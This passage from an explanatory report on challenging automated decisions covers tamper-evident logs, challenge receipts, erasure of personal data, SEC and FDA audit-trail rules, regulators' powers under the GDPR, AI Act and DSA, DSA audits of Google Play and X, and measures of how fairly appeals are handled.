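- 3 × 48 + 7 × 78 = 690, which leaves 90;
- 3 × 90 + 7 × 74 = 788, which leaves 88.

She has reached the root without seeing anyone else's entry. This kind of check is called an inclusion proof. If the bank had altered the letter so that its hash became 40, the same steps would have given 87, 53 and finally 77, which does not match the root.

A consistency proof shows that the bank has only added entries to the log. Suppose the log had four entries and a root of 90 on Monday, and eight entries and a root of 88 on Tuesday. An auditor who has both roots asks the bank to prove that Tuesday's log extends Monday's. The bank sends 74, the hash of the four new entries, and 3 × 90 + 7 × 74 again leaves 88, so Monday's entire log is the left half of Tuesday's. Proofs are longer when the old log doesn't fill exactly the left half of the new one. *Certificate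 Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) gives an example in which a log grows from three entries to seven and the proof needs four hashes.

The toy rule would not stop a dishonest bank, which could try slightly different wordings of a false letter until one gave 37. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible results, far too many for this to work. Laurie and colleagues also put one prefix before entries and another before pairs when hashing them, so that nobody can pass off the hash of a pair as the hash of an entry.

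Each doubling of the log adds one hash to an inclusion proof. A log of eight entries needs three hashes, and a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries needs 20, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. A consistency proof for the larger log needs at most 21 hashes. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 entries a second on one processor core. At that rate, a bank that refused a million loans a year could log all the refusals in about ten minutes.

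Certificate Transparency uses this kind of tree for website certificates, the files that let a browser check that it has reached the real site. Anyone can search the logs for certificates wrongly issued in a site's name. Laurie and colleagues note that the method would also work for other data.

### Giving the root to an outsider

The proofs are worthless if the bank can show different people different roots. It could show Kos a log that contains the letter and show the regulator one that omits it, and both logs would pass every test. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log operator could do this, but leave the remedy to others. Crosby and Wallach suggest that people compare the roots they receive, or that the organisation publish each root where everyone sees the same one. A bank can do the latter easily by sending the day's root to the regulator every evening for the regulator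 to post online. The root is only 32 bytes, and no one can learn anything about a customer from it.

A trusted timestamp provides some of the same protection. An independent service signs the root together with the date and time, which proves that the log existed in that form by then. It doesn't prove that the bank made each entry promptly. With daily publication the bank can still rewrite an entry until the evening, and with monthly publication it may have four weeks. Employee 3317's invented entry would be detected, because the root published on 30 March cannot cover an entry written in June.

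A regulator gains very little from storing the roots if it never asks the bank for a proof. Crosby and Wallach point out that an organisation can safely falsify an entry if it knows that nobody will check it, so their design needs frequent audits and at least one honest auditor.

### Receipts for missing challenges

Cryptography can show that nobody has changed an entry since a certain date, but not that the entry was true when someone made it. If employee 3317 had ticked "evidence considered" on 30 March without opening the letter, the tree would have preserved the false tick, just as it would have preserved Horizon's false shortfalls.

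The tree also can't show that a challenge is missing if the bank never entered it. Someone outside the bank has to know that the challenge exists and be able to prove it, and the obvious person is the challenger. Certificate Transparency is a suitable model. When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp, and anyone who has seen the timestamp can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log. If the log's operator can't supply that proof, the timestamp is evidence against the operator.

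For Kos, a receipt would work like this:

1. She submits her challenge at 18:20 on 9 March. The bank's software at once returns a receipt with the case reference, the time, the hash of what she sent and a promise to log it within 24 hours. The bank's digital signature covers all of this.
2. The bank logs the challenge, and the regulator posts the new root the next evening.
3. Kos's phone, or her debt adviser's software, requests an inclusion proof and checks it against the posted root.
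4. If no valid proof arrives, she sends the receipt to the regulator. The bank can't plausibly deny having had her challenge.

If the bank refused to issue a receipt, Kos would know straight away that something was wrong and could send the challenge again by registered post. Receipts are less useful to people who complain by phone, unless the bank texts them the same information, and they don't help people who give up halfway through the form.

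Only a small share of challengers need to check. Suppose the bank leaves out 2% of challenges and 150 randomly chosen receipt holders ask for proof. Each has a 98% chance of finding their challenge in the log, so the chance that all 150 do is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or just under 5%. The chance that at least one person finds a challenge missing is therefore about 95%. It falls to 78% if the bank leaves out 1%, and to 14% if it leaves out 0.1%. The number of people who need to check for a 95% chance of detection is roughly three divided by the share left out, so 1,500 people would have to check if 0.2% were missing.

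The calculation assumes that every challenger got a receipt, including those whose challenges the bank left out, and that everyone who checks uses the same root and reports any failure. It also assumes that the checks are independent, which is close enough when there are many challenges. The odds of finding an omission are slightly better in a small log. If 20 of 1,000 challenges are missing, 150 checks have about a 96% chance of finding at least one.

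The assumption most likely to fail is that the checkers are a random sample. People who check their receipts are probably more confident and better advised than those who don't. A bank that guessed who would check could leave out only challenges from other people, such as customers who write in poor English, and 150 successful checks would then show very little. It would be safer for a regulator or consumer organisation to choose challengers at random and check their receipts for them. A software fault can lose a file, so one missing challenge doesn't prove that the bank intended to cheat, but it does give the regulator a reason to find out how many others are missing.

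### Erasing the letter and keeping the proof

The bank has a privacy duty to delete personal data it no longer needs, but if it removed Kos's letter from the append-only log, the tree's root would change and every proof would fail. The usual solution is to store the letter in an ordinary database and put only its hash in the tree, so that the bank can delete the letter without changing the root.

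However, a plain hash may reveal the data. A century has only about 36,500 dates, so anyone with the hash of a date of birth can hash them all in a fraction of a second and see which one matches. The bank should add a salt, a long random number unique to each entry, and hash it together with the data. Cryptographers call the result a salted commitment. When the retention period ends, the bank deletes the letter and the salt. The commitment stays in the tree and all the proofs still work, but nobody can test guesses about the letter without also guessing the salt.

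The bank can instead encrypt each customer's file with a separate key, put the hash of the encrypted file in the tree and eventually destroy the key. This suits organisations with many backups, because destroying one key makes every copy unreadable. But the encrypted file may survive for decades, and it stays secret only if nobody has kept the key or broken the encryption. Salted commitments are safer when the bank can find and delete all the copies.

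After deletion, the tree still proves that the bank logged something at that position on 9 March, but nobody can tell from the tree alone what it was. If Kos has kept her letter and the bank put the salt on her receipt, she could prove years later that the bank had received exactly that document.

Whether the remaining hash is still personal data depends on who holds it and what else they have. The GDPR's test is whether anyone could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. The hash is personal data for the bank as long as the bank has the letter and the salt. The root that the regulator posts is almost certainly not personal data, because it combines thousands of entries. In EDPS v SRB in 2025, the Court of Justice similarly ruled that the same coded data can be personal for an organisation that can identify the people and not for one that can't.

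Once the bank has deleted the salt, there is a good argument that the hash is no longer personal data, unless the entry beside it still contains "L-20418" and another database links that number to Kos. Her own copy of the salt also complicates the argument, because anyone who obtained it with the letter could match them to the hash. A careful bank would therefore treat the hash as personal data and justify keeping it, which should be easy because the hash reveals so little.

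Crosby and Wallach also describe a way to delete old entries and prove that no others were deleted. The software labels each entry, for example with the date its retention period ends, and every hash further up the tree also covers the latest date beneath it. If the bank deletes a whole branch, an auditor can see from the label at its top that every entry in it had expired. A retention hold, like the one in Marek Dolan's case, needs extra care because it is placed after the software has fixed the date. The proof would show that the original period had ended, but not that nobody had placed a hold.

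### Two American rules and the draft standards

Older record-keeping laws rely less on mathematics and more on inspection. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applies Rule 17a-4 to broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or themselves. The rule used to require write-once storage for electronic records. Since 2023, firms have been able to choose an audit trail instead, partly so that they can use their everyday business systems, according to the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023). The trail must show when each change or deletion was made and, where applicable, who made it, and it must allow the firm to re-create the original record.

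The current rule in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, also requires the system to check automatically that it is storing records completely and accurately. Firms must have a backup or similar protection against losing access to the records. A senior executive or an unaffiliated third party must promise in writing to give regulators the records if the firm fails to. The third party protects against obstruction by the firm, but it doesn't hold a fingerprint of the records that would reveal an alteration.

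The audit trail covers only the records that the rules require. WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) gives the example of a firm's daily list of trades, where the trail covers the list but not every update during the day. A challenge log would need a stricter rule, because the order in which a reviewer opened documents and wrote reasons is part of the evidence. The SEC may change its rules again. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that the agency had two record-keeping proposals on its agenda for October.

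The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a comparable rule in part 11 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which applies to electronic records that companies keep under FDA rules, such as those on drug manufacturing. The eCFR's *Controls for closed systems* requires a computer-generated, time-stamped audit trail, and changes must not obscure earlier information. Companies must keep the trail at least as long as the record it concerns, limit access, and check that each user is authorized to do what they are doing.

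In *What 21 CFR Part 11 §11.10(e) Actually Requires of an Audit Trail*, Buta calls the audit-trail clause one of the most "under-implemented" requirements in the field, nearly three decades after it came into force. Many teams log only who changed what and when.

The two rules differ most in what they add to the audit trail. The SEC's rule is stronger on getting records from an uncooperative firm, while the FDA's is better at controlling the work because it requires systems, where appropriate, to enforce the permitted order of steps. A bank's software could similarly prevent reviewers from closing a review until they had opened every document the customer sent. With that control, Employee 3317 would at least have had to open Kos's letter before closing the review.

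Both rules would make it hard for an employee to backdate an entry. They offer less protection against a company that controls its own audit trail, because neither requires the company to give a root to an outsider or a receipt to the customer. A regulator could add both requirements without making companies replace their existing systems.

Work on AI logging standards has concentrated on the system log. The international draft ISO/IEC 24970 sets requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems and is meant for use with a risk management system, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. A European draft, prEN 18229-1, refers to it and is intended to support compliance with the AI Act. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that neither draft was finished, though the international one had reached its final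 stage and the European one its enquiry stage. VDE, a German engineering association, lists logging topics for the European draft that include monitoring by deployers and remote biometric identification but not challenges. A company that followed both standards would therefore still have to decide how to protect its challenge log.

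## How regulators obtain and audit the records

A tamper-evident log is of little use until someone outside the organisation examines it. Regulators in the EU and the UK have broad legal powers to inspect these logs, but only enough staff to visit a fraction of the organisations they supervise. So they also rely on figures that organisations report and, for the largest online platforms, on auditors the platforms hire.

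### Five ways to see the records

| Route | What it reveals | What it costs | How a firm can frustrate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic return | Totals or rows from every reporting firm, so unusual firms stand out | Little per firm for the regulator; the firm has to build the report | Not logging some challenges, or choosing categories that hide reversals |
| Demand for documents | Whatever the regulator knows to ask for, including single files | Little to send, but many hours to read the answers | Replying late, reading the request narrowly or sending thousands of irrelevant pages |
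| Inspection | How reviewers work, what their software lets them do and what they remember | Skilled staff on site, and in some countries a court warrant | Preparing staff and files before an announced visit |
| Audit paid for by the firm | The auditor's conclusions and a summary of the tests, but seldom the cases | The firm pays; the regulator still has to question the result | Picking the auditor, setting lenient benchmarks and blacking out the tests |
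| Public register | Patterns that journalists, researchers and challengers can check | A database, and the risk of identifying people | Sending rows late, twice or not at all, or filling them with vague codes |

These routes work best in sequence. Returns like Seattle's cover every company. If one bank reports almost no reversals in a year when its rivals reversed a third of their refusals, the regulator can ask it for a hundred files. If those files look suspiciously tidy, an inspector can watch the reviewers work.

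A written demand can miss records that the regulator doesn't know exist. If the regulator asked Irena Kos's bank for "all correspondence about the complaint", it would get her letter and the bank's reply, but not the software record showing that nobody opened the letter, because that record isn't correspondence. With a standard list of fields, the regulator could ask for that record by name.

### The legal powers

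Data protection authorities have the widest powers over a case like Kos's. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, they can carry out audits, obtain access to personal data and order an organisation to provide any information they need. They can also enter premises and examine equipment, subject to national procedure. These powers cover a reviewer's notes and emails even if no law required the bank to create them. An organisation that refuses access risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

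In the UK, the ICO uses two main kinds of notice. An information notice requires an organisation to send information or documents. An assessment notice lets ICO staff enter premises, inspect records, watch the processing and interview employees. Anyone who destroys or falsifies requested material to keep it from the ICO commits an offence. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also lets the ICO demand a report from an outside expert. The organisation pays for the report, but the ICO must approve the expert.

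The AI Act's powers mainly concern the AI system itself. Under Article 21, a provider that receives a reasoned request from a regulator must supply the documents that demonstrate compliance and give access to the automatic logs it controls. This would matter to Marek Dolan if the recruitment vendor held the log instead of the hotel group. Article 21 is one of the postponed duties and applies to recruitment systems from 2 December 2027.

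Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities full access to a provider's documentation and to the data used to train and test the system. They can obtain the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have found that tests based on the data and documentation are not enough. For a bank's credit scoring system, the authority is normally the financial supervisor, which may already examine the bank's complaint files.

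Article 77 gives bodies that protect fundamental rights access to documents that the AI Act requires. Dolan might approach one of these, such as an equality body, about the system's treatment of foreign diplomas. Originally, the equality body could ask the company directly for the documents. Since the 2026 amendment, it asks the market surveillance authority, which gets them from the company where necessary. The equality body deals with only one office but has to wait for that office to act. Article 77 doesn't cover challenge logs, because the Act doesn't require them.

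The European Commission shares enforcement of the DSA against the largest platforms with national regulators. Under Article 67, it can send a platform a simple request for information, which the platform may decline, or issue a binding decision that requires an answer. It can fine a platform up to 1% of annual turnover for a misleading answer to either. Article 69 lets inspectors enter premises, copy records and require explanations of algorithms and data handling. Article 72 lets the Commission order access to databases and require a platform to keep the documents needed to check its compliance. Such a retention order could cover records of every complaint, rather than just one person's.

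KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) reports that the Commission had sent 58 requests for information since the DSA took effect. Fifteen led to investigations, of which three had ended, two with binding commitments and one with a fine. Most requests concerned systemic risks, recommender systems, advertising or the protection of minors, so the Commission seems to have rarely used this power to examine complaint handling.

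### Trade secrets

A company's claim that its scoring formula is a trade secret is rarely a good reason to keep records from a regulator, whose staff have a legal duty of confidentiality. It is harder to decide how much the regulator may pass on to the challenger.

The EU's Court of Justice considered how far a trade secret can limit an explanation in the Austrian mobile phone case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). Dun & Bradstreet had produced the automated credit assessment behind the refusal. An Austrian court found that the company had not explained the assessment properly, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that ruling, decided that the company had done enough. The customer went back to court, and the judges in Vienna referred the question to the Court of Justice.

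Austrian law normally denied people access to their data if this would endanger a trade secret. The Court of Justice rejected such a general rule because the authority or court that receives the disputed material has to weigh access against secrecy in each case. A company that claims secrecy therefore has to show the material to that authority or court, and a weak claim may do the company more harm than good.

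Little in a challenge log is a trade secret. Kos's bank could argue that competitors would like to know the weights in its scoring model, but it could not plausibly argue this about the date her letter arrived or whether anyone opened it. A regulator should make the bank mark each field it considers secret and give a reason, so that the bank cannot withhold the whole file from Kos because one number is confidential.

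### The Irish investigation of X

A company can also go to court to stop an investigation. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, supervises X under the DSA because the company's EU headquarters is in Dublin. In late 2025, the regulator began investigating X's complaint handling, including whether people who report a post can appeal when X leaves it up. The Irish Times' *Irish media regulator believes Elon Musk has ‘decisive influence’ over X* (2026) reported in June that X's owner was trying to halt the investigation and that X could be fined up to 6% of its turnover.

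*Elon Musk's X brings another five judicial review actions* (Brennan, 2026) reported five more cases in July. X also argued that the regulator was exceeding its powers in how it handled users' complaints, but lost that argument on 8 October, according to *Elon Musk’s ‘X’ loses High Court challenge handling of complaints* (The Irish Times, 2026). The ruling matters for access to evidence because users' complaints are one of the few sources that the platform doesn't control.

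In November the High Court rejected Musk's own challenge. The Irish Times' *High Court rejects Elon Musk’s ‘lead’ challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigation* (2026) reports that the judge called the ruling a "form of lead judgment" that would allow shorter judgments in the other cases. Irish Legal News' *High Court* reports that the court has lifted a stay that had put the investigation on hold.

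A second challenge failed on 7 December. O'Loughlin (2026) reports in *Elon Musk fails in second challenge against Irish media watchdog* that the court accepted that the "provider" of a platform can be more than one legal entity. If only the Irish subsidiary had counted, X might have argued that the regulator could not obtain records held by its American companies.

The regulator can therefore continue its investigation, about a year after starting it. These rulings concern its right to investigate, and nobody has yet decided whether X's complaint handling breaks the law.

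### How a DSA audit works

Article 37 of the DSA requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor gets access to the relevant data and premises. A firm cannot be the auditor if it has sold the platform related non-audit services in the previous twelve months, has carried out these audits for the platform for more than ten years in a row, or has agreed a fee that depends on the result. If the auditor recommends changes, the platform has one month to explain how it will make them or justify doing something else.

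Delegated Regulation 2024/436 sets out the detailed rules. For each duty, the auditor must reach "reasonable assurance", meaning a high but not absolute level of confidence, and conclude "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that fails one minor duty gets the same overall grade as one that fails twenty. A regulator interested in complaints therefore has to read the conclusions on Article 20.

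Auditors also set a materiality threshold for each duty, the point at which errors are serious enough to change the conclusion. The regulation requires a threshold but does not specify the number. With a threshold of 5%, an auditor who finds that a platform failed to answer 3% of complaints can still conclude that it complied "in all material respects".

Auditors can test compliance in two ways. In control testing, they check the procedures and software that are supposed to produce the right result. In substantive testing, they examine the results themselves, such as individual complaints or the full list of response times.

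Control testing is efficient when a control is automated, because the same code runs every time. But it can miss a failure that no control was designed to prevent. Suppose Kos's bank has software that stops reviewers from closing a case before they enter a decision and a reason. An auditor would find that the software worked in her case, because employee 3317 entered both. To notice the problem, someone would have to compare the reason with her letter.

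### What two auditors tested

The accountancy firm EY audited Google's app store, Google Play, for the year to 31 May 2025, and Google (2025) published the report. BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* covers X from 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. The table lists the auditors' main tests of Article 20.

| Duty | EY at Google Play | BDO at X |
|---|---|---|
| Free electronic complaints for at least six months | Read help pages and notices; sampled appeals for time limits | Inspected the complaint functions and whether they stayed available |
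| Easy access and use | Read the appeal form and checked the links to it | Inspected procedures and the complaint functions |
| Timely, non-discriminatory, diligent and non-arbitrary handling | Examined processing times for all appeals; sampled appeals to check those times and how staff had handled them | Read the reviewers' guidance; checked for recorded grounds, restored content and notice to the user |
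| Prompt notice of the outcome | Inspected the code and an example for automatic notices; sampled manual ones | Checked that notices went out automatically and mentioned out-of-court settlement |
| Qualified staff, not software alone | Checked reviewers' job titles and teams; examined automated decisions | Inspected records and concluded that qualified staff took each decision |

Neither auditor describes asking users whether they could find and complete the form. Both judged it user-friendly by looking at it themselves.

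EY's test of speed was its most informative because it used the records of every appeal, but Google had written the benchmark. Google counts its handling as "timely" if it processes at least 80% of appeals within ten business days, except in special circumstances such as an unusual number of submissions. An appeal also counts as processed when Google rules it invalid or decides that it needs more information. A fifth of appeals could therefore be late, some by months, without breaching the benchmark.

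The 5% materiality threshold doesn't close this gap, because EY applied it to a benchmark that already allows 20% of appeals to be late. Even a successful appeal that Google handles on time can take about four weeks to have any effect, because Google allows itself ten business days to process it and usually up to ten more to reverse the decision. Google also updated its benchmark for "timely", effective from the start of the audit year, so a positive conclusion may not mean the same thing from one year to the next.

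Platforms must give priority to reports of illegal content from organisations known as "trusted flaggers", and EY was stricter about these reports than about appeals. Google Play received only four such reports in the year and handled one too slowly, so EY's conclusion was negative. For appeals, EY would have accepted up to one in five being late.

EY also gave a negative conclusion on notifying people of the outcome. In June 2024, Google did not inform app developers and other appellants of the outcome of disputes about apps without undue delay. It then added staff, trained them and reduced the backlog, and EY's sample from July onwards was satisfactory. June was about 8% of the audit year, which was more than the threshold allowed. The finding is useful to a regulator because it includes a date, a cause and a remedy.

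EY did not state how many appeals it sampled for any of these tests. Its general rule was to sample 10% of cases, with a minimum of five and a maximum of 25. When it could not rely on several controls, it enlarged the sample, for example to 60, or did other work. If it found one error that seemed random in a sample of 25, it checked at least 15 more cases.

The maximum is the same whether a platform receives 300 appeals or three million. A sample of 25 or even 60 appeals can easily miss a fault that affects one in a hundred. It is even less suited to finding discrimination, which usually appears as a difference between groups. If reviewers reject appeals in Polish more often than appeals in English, each rejection may still look reasonable on its own.

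BDO gave X a positive conclusion on every part of Article 20, but the published report gives readers little basis for judging that conclusion. X's version has gaps where BDO named the documents and cases it had inspected. It gives no sample sizes, even in an appendix headed "Test Procedures and Sampling Methodology", which explains what inquiry, observation and inspection are. BDO checked that X restored content "within the defined timelines", but the report doesn't include those timelines.

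Platforms may remove confidential information from the public version if they give the Commission and the national regulator the full report and their reasons. Google did this more carefully. For example, where it blacked out the number of unfounded complaints that leads to a suspension, it noted that the missing words were an internally defined number.

BDO's treatment of materiality is also hard to follow. For each part of Article 20, it wrote that "no materiality has been applied in our testing", yet concluded that X complied "in all material respects". BDO may have treated every error as important, or it may have had no fixed standard for deciding which errors mattered.

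X reported no out-of-court disputes for the whole period, so its auditor, BDO, had none to test. BDO concluded "positive with comments" because X had a process ready in case one arose. A regulator could easily check that there were none, since certified settlement bodies must report each year on the disputes they receive. Medicare's regulator similarly compares a plan's appeals with the independent reviewer's files.

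### Twenty-three audits compared

KPMG compared the second round of audits, which covered 21 large platforms and two search engines, with the first. Article 20(5) requires platforms to notify people of complaint outcomes. In the second round, 24% of conclusions on this duty were negative, up from 15%, while 19% were positive with comments and 57% were positive. Negative conclusions across all duties fell from 11% to 6%, so platforms seem to have had particular trouble with notification. KPMG found that most negative conclusions on Article 20 concerned delays, such as slow handling or late notice of the result.

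The increase is less dramatic than it sounds because there are only 21 platforms, so 24% is about five of them, and one more or less changes the figure by nearly five points. Four companies were also being audited for the first time. The figures could have risen because practice got worse, because newcomers were unprepared, or because auditors looked harder.

The way auditors report can change the results too. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, Wikipedia was the only service without negative conclusions in the first round of audits, but in the second it had the highest share of them in KPMG's comparison. Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion for each article of the Act, and KPMG counted that opinion for every duty in the article. So one failure under Article 20 could count several times for Wikipedia but only once for another platform.

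KPMG also found that some auditors disclosed their methods more clearly than others. Some listed the approach to each duty in a table, while others did not consistently say whether they had tested controls or cases. The auditor of the online shop Zalando never considered the controls sufficient on their own, so it always tested results as well. A positive conclusion about Zalando may therefore rest on stronger evidence than the same conclusion about another company.

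KPMG firms carry out DSA audits, so the company has a commercial interest in the audits appearing useful. Readers can still use its counts, because anyone can compare them with the published reports. Its headline about "steady improvement" calls for more caution, because the companies that sell the audits also decide what counts as a failure.

### Who sets the standard

Critics object that platforms choose and pay their own auditors and write the benchmarks they are audited against. Their main example is X, whose first auditor, the consultancy FTI, recommended a series of changes. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) argues that X hired BDO instead of working towards those changes, and asks how seriously the Commission takes the audits. The article is mainly about systemic risks, but a platform can just as easily change auditors after a bad audit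 of its complaint handling.

Platforms may legally change auditors, and the DSA requires them to after ten years. A new firm may also notice things the old one missed. But when a failure disappears from the next report, regulators should check whether the platform fixed it or the new auditor used a different test. This is difficult to establish for complaints in X's second audit because so many details of the tests are missing.

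Auditors have a reasonable explanation for using benchmarks that platforms propose. EY points out that its professional standards prohibit it from inventing its own criteria. The DSA sets no number for words such as "timely", so the platform proposes one and EY decides whether it is reasonable. EY may accept a benchmark and still recommend improvements. If EY considers the benchmark insufficient, it concludes either that the platform failed the duty or that EY lacks the criteria to reach a conclusion.

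This answer leaves the problem for the regulator to solve. If the Commission published a common benchmark (say, 95% of complaints answered within 14 days, with the longest waits listed separately), auditors could apply it without breaking their own rules. Until it does, answering 80% within ten business days counts as reasonable mainly because no authority has rejected that standard.

The evidence that the auditors are independent is weaker. EY disclosed that it also audits Google's parent company, Alphabet, and buys advertising and other services from Google on market terms. It concluded that these purchases did not affect its independence, and the accountancy rules allow them. BDO reported that it followed international independence rules. These safeguards catch obvious conflicts, but an auditor that hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to accept a lenient benchmark.

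Audits may also miss the duties most in doubt, because an auditor can decline to judge duties that are already under investigation. BDO declined to judge ten of X's duties because the Commission was investigating them and BDO did not know what standard the Commission was applying. BDO's overall opinion on X was therefore negative, although it had reached no negative conclusion on any single duty. KPMG notes that Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion, also because of ongoing investigations. Article 20 was not among the ten duties, but by BDO's reasoning an auditor could decline to judge X's complaint handling for as long as the Irish investigation lasts.

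BDO's positive conclusion on Article 20 does not necessarily contradict the Irish investigation, since the regulator may be asking a different question and has found no breach so far. But the regulator's staff should ask for the unredacted audit and BDO's working papers, and repeat the tests on complaints they choose themselves. The regulator could also approve the auditor and set the questions while the platform still pays, following the model of the UK's approved-expert reports.

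### A public register of appeals

A more ambitious proposal is to publish the challenges themselves. The DSA already requires something similar for the original decisions. When a platform removes or restricts a post, it generally has to send its reasons, without personal data, to a public database that the Commission runs. The database does not record the outcomes of appeals, so nobody can use it to calculate how many removals the platform later reversed.

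A register of appeals could add a row under the same reference number, with the date of the challenge, the type of ground, the outcome, the date of correction and the result of any external review. Researchers could then calculate challenge and reversal rates without waiting for an auditor, and compare platforms on a measure the platforms had not chosen.

A register of appeals could have the same quality problems as the existing database. According to KPMG, some platforms monitored only part of the process of sending entries, and auditors found duplicates and missing transmissions. Companies would have an added reason to be careless in reporting appeals, since a complete register would reveal more of their mistakes. A platform with a well-advertised appeal button might also look worse than one that hides it, unless the register showed how many people had been able to appeal.

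Outside social media, the register would be harder to set up. The AI Act provides for an EU database where providers register high-risk systems and public authorities register their use of them. Private users such as Dolan's hotel group generally don't have to register, so the public could not tell which employers' appeals were missing from the register.

Privacy is a stronger objection. A row about a refused loan in a village on a particular day could identify the borrower even without a name, which is why Australia's regulator keeps its complaint rows private. A published credit register would have to replace exact dates with quarters, leave out small areas and merge rare categories. The regulator could keep the precise version for itself.

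If each row had a random reference that only the challenger and the company knew, Kos could look up her own case. She would find that the bank had recorded it as reviewed and upheld on 30 March, with all the evidence considered, and she could tell the regulator that this was untrue. The false entry would be difficult to catch any other way, because an auditor who sampled 25 files would probably never have opened hers.

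## Measuring fairness from outcomes

A regulator that has data with one row per decision can quickly calculate how often a bank's customers challenge refusals and how often they win. It is much harder to judge from those figures whether the procedure is fair, because most of the errors may be in refusals that nobody challenged.

### Six measures

Suppose that Irena Kos's bank refuses 10,000 loans in a year.

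| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge rate | Challenges made ÷ adverse decisions | 300 ÷ 10,000 = 3% |
| Abandonment rate | Challenges given up before a decision ÷ challenges started | 200 ÷ 500 = 40% |
| Time to decision | Date of outcome − date of challenge | 30 March − 9 March = 21 days for Kos |
| Reversal rate | Decisions changed in the challenger's favour ÷ challenges decided | 120 ÷ 300 = 40% |
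| Rate of carrying out outcomes | Reversals fully put into effect by a set date ÷ all reversals | 108 ÷ 120 = 90% |
| Share of errors corrected | Wrong decisions put right ÷ all wrong decisions | About 13%, as calculated below |

All the counts must cover the same set of decisions. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a paper on content moderation, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) of Meta insist on counting each reversal by the date of the original decision, however late the reversal comes. If the bank instead divided this year's reversals by this year's refusals, some of those reversals would be of refusals made last year.

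The reversal rate covers only decided challenges, so a bank can change it by leaving awkward cases open. The regulator should therefore also ask for the number and age of open cases.

Percentages should also be published with the counts behind them. US health insurers publish only percentages for their prior authorisation refusals, and KFF warns that this makes insurers hard to compare, according to Becker's *Payers ranked by prior authorization denial rates*. In earlier Medicare Advantage data, the insurers that required more requests per member refused a smaller share of them, so an insurer with a low refusal rate could still have refused many requests.

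### What a high reversal rate can mean

A bank that reverses 40% of challenged refusals may have a bad scoring system, or its reviewers may be reading what customers send. A rival with the same system might reverse only 5% because its reviewers just re-run the score. The rate also depends on which customers challenge. Suppose a bank refuses 10,000 customers, 100 of them wrongly, and 60 of those challenge, along with 90 of the 9,900 it rightly refused. A reviewer who made no mistakes would reverse 60 of the 150 challenges, or 40%, even though 99% of the refusals were right.

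A laboratory experiment in *School Choice with Appeals* (2026) isolates the effect of the first decisions. Participants applied for school places under one of two assignment rules and could then appeal. "Immediate acceptance" makes placements final in each round, so an applicant can lose a place to someone with lower priority, and an appeal can correct that. "Deferred acceptance" keeps all offers provisional until the end, which prevents such mistakes. In the version where appeals could also succeed by chance, the appeal stage was the same under both rules, but 46% of appeals succeeded under immediate acceptance and 16% under deferred acceptance. The successes under deferred acceptance came entirely from chance, so a reversal rate well above zero doesn't prove that there were errors to correct.

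### Which disputes people pursue

The classic theory of this problem is about lawsuits. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, asked which disputes go to trial instead of settling. They imagined all disputes on a line, ordered by how badly the defendant behaved, with the legal standard as a point on it. The plaintiff wins every case on one side of that point and loses every case on the other. Neither party knows exactly where its own case lies, so each makes an estimate, with some error, and works out the plaintiff's chance of winning. They go to trial when

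P_p − P_d > (C − S) ÷ J

where P_p and P_d are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of that chance, C is what a trial would cost both sides together, S is what settling would cost them, and J is the amount at stake. If the claim is for €10,000 and a trial costs €2,000 more than settling, the two estimates must differ by more than 20 percentage points.

Estimates differ that much mainly in close cases. Klerman and Lee give an example in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*. If the plaintiff thinks the case lies exactly on the legal standard, and the defendant places it one standard deviation further towards its own side, they put the plaintiff's chance of winning at 50% and 16%, and they go to trial. If the plaintiff thinks the case is two standard deviations onto the losing side, the same disagreement gives estimates of about 2% and 0.1%, and they settle. Most trials are therefore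 of close cases. As the parties' estimates become more accurate, the plaintiffs' success rate approaches 50%, provided both sides have the same amount at stake. Priest and Klein concluded that nobody could infer much about the law, or the quality of the claims, from how often plaintiffs win.

That conclusion has not held up well. Klerman and Lee's review covers the main objections. Keith Hylton showed that when one side has better information, it generally wins more often, and Steven Shavell proved that any success rate is possible. Priest and Klein also assumed that, because only 1% of US cases reach trial, about 99% settle, but judges decide many of the others on motions. The real settlement rate is around two thirds, which is too low for the 50% prediction to apply.

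The more basic claim, that tried cases are not a random sample of disputes, has survived. The best evidence Klerman and Lee cite is a study in which experts reviewed the files of settled and tried medical malpractice claims. Of the claims that involved a medical error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of those that didn't. However, *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Helland, Klerman and Lee, 2018) found that settlements and court awards in New York were very similar, which suggests that selection may sometimes be slight.

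A bank's internal review differs from a trial in that refused applicants seldom bargain with the bank. Whether they object probably depends more on how burdensome they find it than on any disagreement about the odds of success. This is closer to the model in Eisenberg and Farber's *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis*, in which people differ in how burdensome they find it to sue. But the better-informed side can still influence which cases are decided, for example when a bank expects to lose a complaint and settles it before the ombudsman rules.

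Klerman and Lee think we can draw some inferences from success rates, for example by comparing decision-makers or periods. If a bank's reversal rate doubles in a month while the number and type of challengers stay the same, a regulator has good reason to ask what changed. But the regulator still can't tell from the rate how many wrong refusals went unchallenged.

### Re-reviewing refusals that nobody challenged

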